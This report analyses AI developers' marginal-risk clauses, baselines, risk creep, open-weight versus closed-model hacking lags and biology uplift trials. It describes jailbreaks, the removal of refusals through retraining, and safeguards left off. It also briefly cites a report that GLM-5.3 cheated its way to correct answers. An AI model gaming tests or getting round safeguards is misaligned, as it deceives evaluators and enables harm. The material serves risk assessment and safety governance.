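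### Has anyone used these clauses?

No developer appears to have publicly lowered a safeguard under a marginal-risk clause. Companies do relax safeguards for other reasons, such as to reduce refusals that obstruct legitimate researchers, so a weaker filter is not evidence that a company has invoked its clause. Anthropic has published the most detailed record, in two Risk Reports under its new policy.

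Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons separately. For known weapons, Anthropic called its models' contribution to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it called the risk low, with substantial uncertainty. It said each rating applied to both marginal and absolute risk.

Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It uses "absolute risk" in an unusual sense, to mean the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Neither measure includes the risk already posed by competitors' poorly safeguarded models, so both ratings could be low while the total risk from all existing models was high.

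Under these definitions, one rating can reasonably cover both. If an industry made up entirely of companies like Anthropic would pose very little risk, Anthropic alone will probably add very little to the real industry's risk. The reasons in the February report don't rely on competitors either. Anthropic argued that its weaker models could not help an attacker much and that its stronger ones had effective protections. It expected a non-expert to need guidance over weeks or months, and said it knew of no publicly available jailbreak that had reliably defeated its biology classifiers since their launch in May 2025.

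The report says that widely known jailbreaks work on most of today's models that lack such classifiers. Anthropic concluded that without such safeguards, attackers could get help relatively easily from whichever model they chose. The same fact could be used to argue that Anthropic's classifiers achieve little, since an attacker can use another company's model. Anthropic did not estimate how many blocked users would switch to another model.

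The second report appeared on August 14, 2026, and covers the period to July 15. It again considers both absolute and marginal risk, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. According to a news item on the trading site Webull, the report rates the risk as low for both known and novel weapons, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. The special duties in Anthropic's policy start only when the industry-wide risk is high, so a low rating does not trigger them.

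Anthropic also corrected its February rating for known weapons from very low to low because of a gap in its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the biology classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search them for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely.

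Before the correction, Anthropic had misjudged the protection on its own product for most of a year, even though it had full access to the evidence. A company that relies on marginal risk could make a similar mistake about a competitor's product, because it would have much less evidence to go on.

The August report also gives rough probabilities for novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it estimates that each hostile group has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, that each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing a weapon much worse than COVID-19, and that there is then a 5–20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying the top of each range gives a 1 in 500 chance per group per decade, or 1 in 50 for ten groups. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 as a high estimate, but Mowshowitz considers it too low even for a world without AI.

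These numbers describe total risk. To get marginal risk from them, Anthropic would have to do the calculation twice, with and without its models, changing mainly the chance that an attempt succeeds. Mowshowitz objects that this chance should depend on how much AI helps.

Comparisons with competitors can also enter a report less formally. Anthropic argues in the August report that its work passes a cost-benefit test, partly because it sets a good example for other developers. Mowshowitz paraphrases this argument as "You should see the other guy." The company needs the approval of the board and the trust only if it presents such an argument as marginal risk analysis.

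### Which baseline do the rules use?

Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies are inconsistent about whether they measure risk against a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, a choice that can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing some harmful project with 2021 tools, a 3.8% chance with the most dangerous model already available, and a 4% chance with a new model. The new model quadruples the chance of success relative to the pre-AI baseline, but raises it by only about 5% relative to the post-AI baseline. A company could truthfully report either "large uplift" or "little uplift", so readers need to know which baseline it used.

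The companies' rules use both kinds:

| Rule | What it compares the model with | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Pre-AI |
| Anthropic's threshold for known weapons | Not stated | Unclear |
| OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology | Tools available in 2021 | Pre-AI |
| OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards | A rival's system | Post-AI |
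| Meta's "uniquely enable" test | Not stated | Unclear |
| Microsoft's risk assessment | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Post-AI |
| Amazon's thresholds | Other publicly available research or tools | Probably post-AI |

OpenAI's use of both comparisons is defensible, because the one with 2021 shows whether a model has a dangerous capability and the one with a rival shows whether a safeguard still makes a difference. The problem is greater when a threshold has no baseline. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, for example, covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, but the policy does not specify whether that means compared with a textbook, a search engine or another company's chatbot.

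Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to have the same gap. In February, it covered AI that could significantly help groups such as moderately well-funded teams with expert members. Since May, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives an example of "otherwise": a world where the best available models are those from 2023. The baseline is now clearer, but the required capability seems to be higher. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model might have crossed the February threshold, since the company believes that the model can significantly help well-resourced attackers if it has no safeguards. Anthropic judges that it does not cross the current threshold.

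Even if a company keeps its baseline fixed, it can change its standard by changing how much uplift it tolerates. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to revise a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous but doesn't technically cross it. If he is right, the wording of a threshold is only a rough guide to what a company will decide.

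### Risk creep

Against a moving baseline, small increases can add up unnoticed, and they add up faster when each one builds on the last. Suppose the risk before the first release is 100 units and each release adds 5% to the level before it:

| Releases | Increase reported for the latest release | Total increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |

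If each release raises risk by 5% over the previous level, a baseline of 100 units grows to 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163 units, after ten releases. A policy that allowed any release that raised risk by less than 10% would allow fifteen such releases, although together they would more than double the risk. Five developers that each release two models a year would raise risk by 63% within a year, and each would be responsible for only two of the ten increases.

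This arithmetic shows what a rule would permit and does not predict what will happen. A release that only duplicates an existing model may add no risk, and better defenses can reduce the risk from all models.

Suppose every developer agreed to measure against a fixed baseline and keep the total rise below 25%. The first four releases would bring it to 22%, and the fifth would exceed the limit, even though the fifth company had added no more, in percentage terms, than each of the others. That company would have to hold back its model or pay for stronger safeguards while the other four kept selling theirs. It would probably then ask to measure against the current market instead, so a fixed limit can lead back to the collective action problem that Anthropic describes.

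The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI companies to work on safety, has considered both approaches. The main argument for a fixed baseline is that results from different years and companies remain comparable. A fixed baseline also prevents a company's model from looking safer just because a reckless competitor released a dangerous one. And the company can plan its safeguards, since the threshold does not move when someone else releases a model.

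A fixed baseline, however, becomes less realistic each year. Almost everyone who might misuse a model in 2026 can also use other models, so a comparison with 2021 overstates what one more model changes. A company that strictly used that baseline might maintain an expensive safeguard that no longer prevented any harm. The conditions of 2021 are also getting harder to recreate in experiments, because volunteers allowed to use only the internet now see AI-written answers in their search results, and many have learned to work with chatbots.

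A moving baseline avoids these problems because it reflects what an attacker could do today. However, it allows risk creep and needs constant updating. An assessment from March may be wrong by June if someone has released a better open-weight model, or if a model that seemed equally good turns out to fail at the tasks that matter to an attacker.

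## How can a developer estimate what a malicious user could get elsewhere?

The value of a safeguard depends on q, a blocked user's chance of success with a substitute, and p, the same user's chance with the developer's own unguarded model. Nobody can measure either directly, because serious attacks are rare and attackers don't publish their success rates. Developers and government institutes instead test the models and infer what a user could do with them.

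To make the estimate, a developer has to name the task and the kind of user, list the substitutes, test how well each does the task, check its safeguards, and work out what it costs to use. The most detailed recent evidence is about hacking, where testers can have a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets.

### The task, the user and the substitutes

The estimate should be for a specific task, because a substitute can be much further behind on some tasks than on others. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. The model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match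 a closed model's performance, was therefore about six months overall and about four months for hacking.

What a malicious user could get elsewhere depends on their skills and resources. A criminal group with its own programmers can rent computing power, run a large model and correct its mistakes, while a novice may depend on whatever a website offers and may not notice a wrong answer. Tests of models working alone are weak evidence of what a novice could do with one, so researchers also run trials with volunteers.

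The list of substitutes should include open-weight models, retrained copies of them, other companies' weakly guarded closed models, and ordinary tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The list soon goes out of date. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, but Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and stronger models followed in the autumn.

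### AISI's study of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI chose these two because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

Both models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

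At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the limit to 50 million tokens. In internal tests, open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

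AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack alone. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

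From these results, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which was further behind on the long network attack. Both models lagged more on that attack than on the short tasks, but AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not stay focused through a long attack.

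The networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded on them might not succeed against a well-protected company. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI could not predict whether open-weight models would soon do the same.

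### Later measurements

Later that July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2, which was only a month older, averaged step 11, and the most capable American models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

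The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. A model scores points for each stage of an attack it builds from a flaw, and the most severe stage is running any code it chooses on the target's machine. The most capable American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

Even a lag of a few months can therefore mean a large gap in ability. If closed models became able to do the most dangerous task during those months, the open-weight model may not be able to do it at all, so a developer cannot work out q from the lag alone.

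By the autumn, open-weight models had made much of the same advance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, an ability that Mythos Preview had been the first to show five months earlier. Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, published the analysis, but independent testers also found the model strong. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the testing company Irregular's thirteen multistage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

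The latest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger protections, one of which has antivirus software running on every machine, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, did about as well on the new networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

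| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 4–5 months |

The last figure depends on whether one counts from Kimi K3.1 Pro's release in October or from November, when Moonshot published the weights. November is the relevant date for someone who wants a copy that nobody can monitor.

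By December, the best closed models were well ahead of Mythos 5. AISI had used Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier of June, noting that it was not Anthropic's most capable model. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general ability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 166, according to an October report (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A developer choosing safeguards for a December model should use that model's ability for p. If a developer's product performs at the June level, Kimi K3.1 Pro may already be an equal substitute at hacking.

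### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights also has to consider what other people could turn the model into. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained versions to be as dangerous as they could make them and compared these with other companies' models. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

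"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, one trained for biology and one for hacking, with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. For biology, the paper also compares gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's three other tests. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, although its lead was small or within the margin of error on most tests. Its clearest lead was in finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures. On four other tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

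In hacking, the extra training barely helped, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. They mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up on a promising approach or wasting time on slow commands, rather than because they lacked security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but that the marginal risk was small, and OpenAI counted this in favor of the release. The researchers admitted that they had not given rival models the same dangerous training as gpt-oss, so they had underestimated what attackers could do with those models. This error would exaggerate the risk gpt-oss added, so it does not weaken their conclusion.

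The result applies only to 2025. Every model in OpenAI's test failed the simulated networks, but less than a year later Kimi K3 completed a different network, The Last Ones, without help. A developer who compared a new release with gpt-oss and its rivals would now learn very little about what attackers can already get.

### Safeguards and price

The safeguards on a substitute model can look stronger or weaker depending on how the tester asks. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them. When CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated criminal purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. The value of q would therefore differ for each kind of request.

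The results can also depend on where the model runs. CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that the developer's online service might behave differently. A novice would probably use an online service, which may have filters and keep records. A skilled user could run the weights privately and remove the refusals, so the original model's refusal rate hardly matters for that user.

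The developer needs to test its own model without safeguards, because p is the success rate without them. AISI and CAISI switched off the main safeguards when they tested the closed American models for this reason. An outsider who tested the public version would measure the combined effect of the model's ability and its safeguards.

Price affects how many people can use a substitute and how often they can try. At advertised prices, one run of up to 100 million tokens on AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. In AISI's comparison of short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

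The cost difference depends on which closed model the tester picks. CAISI (2026) compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar overall ability, and found that V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across seven tests. A model that is cheaper per run can also cost more per success. Suppose one model costs $46 per run and succeeds one time in ten, while another costs $85 per run and succeeds six times in ten. Each success then costs $460 with the first model and about $142 with the second.

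Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, give about a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker who can work in private, for example by searching published code for flaws. Wallace and colleagues point out that making hundreds of attempts on a live system would probably deter someone who wants to stay unnoticed.

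More recent prices show that ordinary criminals can afford even expensive attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox users had not yet received to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Faisal reports that a successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run on AISI's new networks cost about $42.

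### Where estimates go wrong

Developers can easily mistake equal benchmark scores for equal usefulness. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI, using tests that included unpublished ones, put it about eight months behind. Easy tests also hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5% on a set of high-school mathematics problems, but on ExploitBench CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of benchmarks cannot fairly compare models from different eras.

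CAISI's statistical method shows why the difficulty of the task matters. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ as

1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

In this model, a fixed difference in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4-Pro at 800. A difference of 400 means ten times the odds, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. V4-Pro is still a much closer substitute for GPT-5.5 on easy tasks than on hard ones. It would succeed about 88% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, but about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

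A model may also have seen a test's answers during training. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in published code. Code that the model remembered from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. An attacker facing unfamiliar software would not have that advantage. Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models, so memorization can inflate p as well as q.

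A developer who relies on a general index might overestimate how far open-weight models have caught up at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one such index in October, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. But AISI's tests put Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability level with that of a closed model from June.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for such differences. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's models. If it did, Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked the most advanced hacking answers, leaving Kimi K3 few to learn from. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, a developer that removes its safeguard may also improve the substitute, and so raise the q that it had treated as fixed.

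A developer can also set q too low by testing a competitor's model poorly. It knows how to get the best from its own model but may give the competitor's only a quick trial. It will then keep a safeguard that achieves little and makes its model somewhat less useful to legitimate users. This error is safer than setting q too high.

Some of a rival's safeguards are hard to see from outside. Its closed model may answer a test question while staff review the account and later ban it. Safeguards can also be part of the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Removing the model's refusals doesn't restore knowledge that it never learned.

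It is uncertain how much such cuts to training data reduce a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering data greatly reduced a model's dangerous biological knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 at hacking, so it remained a capable tool for attackers despite whatever Moonshot removed.

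AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. A four-month lag in hacking is no evidence of a four-month lag in biology. In the gpt-oss study, for example, the altered model was close to o3 in biology but failed every simulated network, and web access helped it with biology questions but hardly helped with hacking. An attacker with a working program may also be nearly finished, but someone with correct biological instructions still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

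### How an error in q changes the answer

By the formula, the safeguard prevents Nb(p − dq) successes, where d is the switching rate. If a developer overestimates q by a small percentage, it underestimates the safeguard's value by that percentage multiplied by

dq/(p − dq)

This multiplier grows quickly as the substitute becomes nearly equal. In the earlier example with a nearly equal substitute, p was 2%, q was 1.9% and d was 0.95, so the multiplier is about 9. Overestimating q by 5% would cut the estimated number of successes prevented from 1.8 to 0.9. In the example with a weaker substitute, where q was 1.5% and d was 0.6, the same overestimate would lower the estimate by only 4%.

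The choice of measure can matter much more than a 5% error. Kimi K3's July results give four different values of q/p, if one treats the scores as stand-ins for a user's chance of success. The last column assumes that every blocked user switches.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best American models | q/p | Protection left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 0.42 | 58% |
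| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | About 0.15 | About 85% |
| Flaws giving full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 | 100% |

With the 1,000 users in the earlier examples, the safeguard would prevent about 7 successes by the first measure and 18 by the last. The last two rows are closer to what an attacker wants, since half of an attack may be worth nothing, but they are based on very few successes. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%, and a model with no successes in 41 runs could still have a success rate of up to about 7%. A developer should therefore report a range for the safeguard's value and say which measure produced it.

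### The "foreign availability" test

US export controls have a formal procedure for a similar question. When an American company wants to sell a controlled product abroad, it may argue that the control is pointless because the buyer can get the same thing from another country. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which is Part 768 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out how the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) examines such claims when the control exists for national security. The alternative must meet four criteria:

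1. The country in question can obtain it in fact.
2. It comes from a source outside the United States.
3. There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
4. Its quality is comparable.

The applicant must supply evidence, such as product names, performance figures, production quantities and manufacturers' catalogs. BIS gathers more evidence from other agencies, including the Departments of Defense and State, and the Secretary of Commerce decides whether the alternative qualifies. If it does, the Secretary normally removes the control or approves the license. The president can keep the control anyway, but must then actively negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the foreign supply.

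Much of this would work for AI. The rule defines comparable quality by function, performance, service life and any other attribute relevant to the control's purpose. A developer following it would compare models on the task that a safeguard is meant to prevent rather than on a general index. The developer would also have to show that the relevant kind of user can actually obtain and run the substitute. For countries outside the rule's list of adversaries, BIS ordinarily doesn't count an item as available if buyers need a license from a government that cooperates with American controls. Similarly, another company's closed model with equally good safeguards would not count as a substitute.

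BIS also guards against a form of risk creep by barring applicants from using a series of individually approved licenses to supply a country with amounts that together defeat the control. No developer's marginal-risk clause has an equivalent limit on the total, and no outside agency decides whether a developer's claim is true.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) further provides that when the Secretary removes a control for this reason, the Secretary also removes controls on similar but less capable items. This rule makes sense for AI up to a point, because a substitute that is good enough for a hard task will usually do for an easier one of the same kind. However, a substitute that matches the model only on easy tasks does not justify dropping a safeguard against hard ones.

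The quantity criterion fits open-weight models poorly because anyone can copy them at almost no cost, whereas a factory can make only so many machine tools. The computing power and skill to run the models remain scarce. The rule also excludes encryption products that the government once controlled as munitions, so companies cannot demand this review for them. Encryption software is probably the closest parallel to a model's weights, since people can copy both freely.

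The procedure may also be too slow. The Secretary has four months to decide on a company's claim, which is about as long as the shortest recent estimates of the capability lag. A developer that began a four-month comparison of its model with GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have finished in October, after Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had both surpassed GLM-5.2.

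## What do controlled trials show about help beyond the alternatives?

An uplift trial measures how well people do with a model's help, rather than how well the model does alone. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, assign them at random to work with or without a model, and give everyone the same safe stand-in for a dangerous task. They compare how many in each group succeed. They assign people at random because those who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't.

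The control group works without the model, and the tools it may use determine what the trial measures. If the control group has only web search, the trial measures how much the model adds to a world without modern AI. If the control group has the best open-weight model, the trial measures how much the model being tested adds to what anyone can already download, which is the difference between p and q in the earlier formula.

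Both quantities affect a safeguard's value. The earlier formula assumed that blocked users who don't switch to another model give up, but they may fall back on web search. If they then succeed with probability w, the number of successes the safeguard prevents is

Nb[p − dq − (1 − d)w]

If none of the people a safeguard blocks switch to an open-weight model, it prevents Nb(p − w) successes, which researchers can estimate with a control group that uses web search. If they all switch, it prevents Nb(p − q), and estimating that requires a control group that uses an open-weight model. Suppose a safeguard blocks 900 people, whose chance of success would be 2% with the new model, 1.8% with the open-weight one and 1% with web search. The safeguard prevents 9 successes if none of them switch, but only 1.8 if they all do.

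### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran the largest trial in a real laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks. The tasks, such as keeping cells alive and producing a harmless virus, stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher and no written procedures.

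A control group of 76 people could use the internet, but Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Active Site blocked models from all other companies, including the Chinese open-weight models, and had no separate group for open-weight models.

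The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

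Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded there about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis of all five tasks together, which estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

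The effect was smaller than test scores would have suggested. OpenAI's o3, one of the available models, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a trial co-author's reflections published by METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong.

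A rise in success at laboratory tasks also need not produce an equal rise in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial that found AI multiplied success by five. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

Earlier laboratory trials were much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience used either a reasoning model or only the internet. Anthropic ran an eight-person pilot in 2024 and saw no benefit from its model, Claude, but the tasks were basic and the internet-only group did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement.

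### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices much more with biology questions they could answer at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with their normal safeguards on. The study had no open-weight group.

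Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

The headline figure makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who did the programming tasks, but the other ten, who answered most of the written questions, alternated between working with and without AI. The study may also understate what the models could do without safeguards, because the safeguards were on, although about 90% of participants gave no sign of trouble with them.

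AI did not help on one problem set, a long virology exercise on which the control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. The researchers had given everyone the published paper describing the underlying method, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, access to an existing open-weight model might also remove much of a new model's advantage, and a trial whose control group has only web search would not reveal this.

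### Planning a weapon on paper

Developers have mostly run cheaper trials, in which people write a plan and experts grade it. In Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had versions of Claude without safeguards. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. The groups had only 8 to 10 members each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

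*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists these effects as 2.53 times the control group's score for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. The choice of control group matters a great deal, because if Sonnet 4 had been freely downloadable, the relevant comparison for Opus 4 would have been with Sonnet 4. That ratio is about 1.5 (2.53 divided by 1.70), and it would be very uncertain with so few people per group.

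Gupta and colleagues also ran a much larger trial for Amazon, with 527 non-experts and an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. Participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. One group used only a traditional search engine, a second used the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on another day. No group used an existing open-weight model.

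The researchers found "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, and none for biological ones. But their definition was strict, requiring an improvement to be statistically significant and to cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. A rise from 3% to 12% in a plan's estimated chance of success would not meet that threshold, even though the chance would quadruple. The result for biology therefore does not rule out an increase that would matter in a rare but catastrophic attack.

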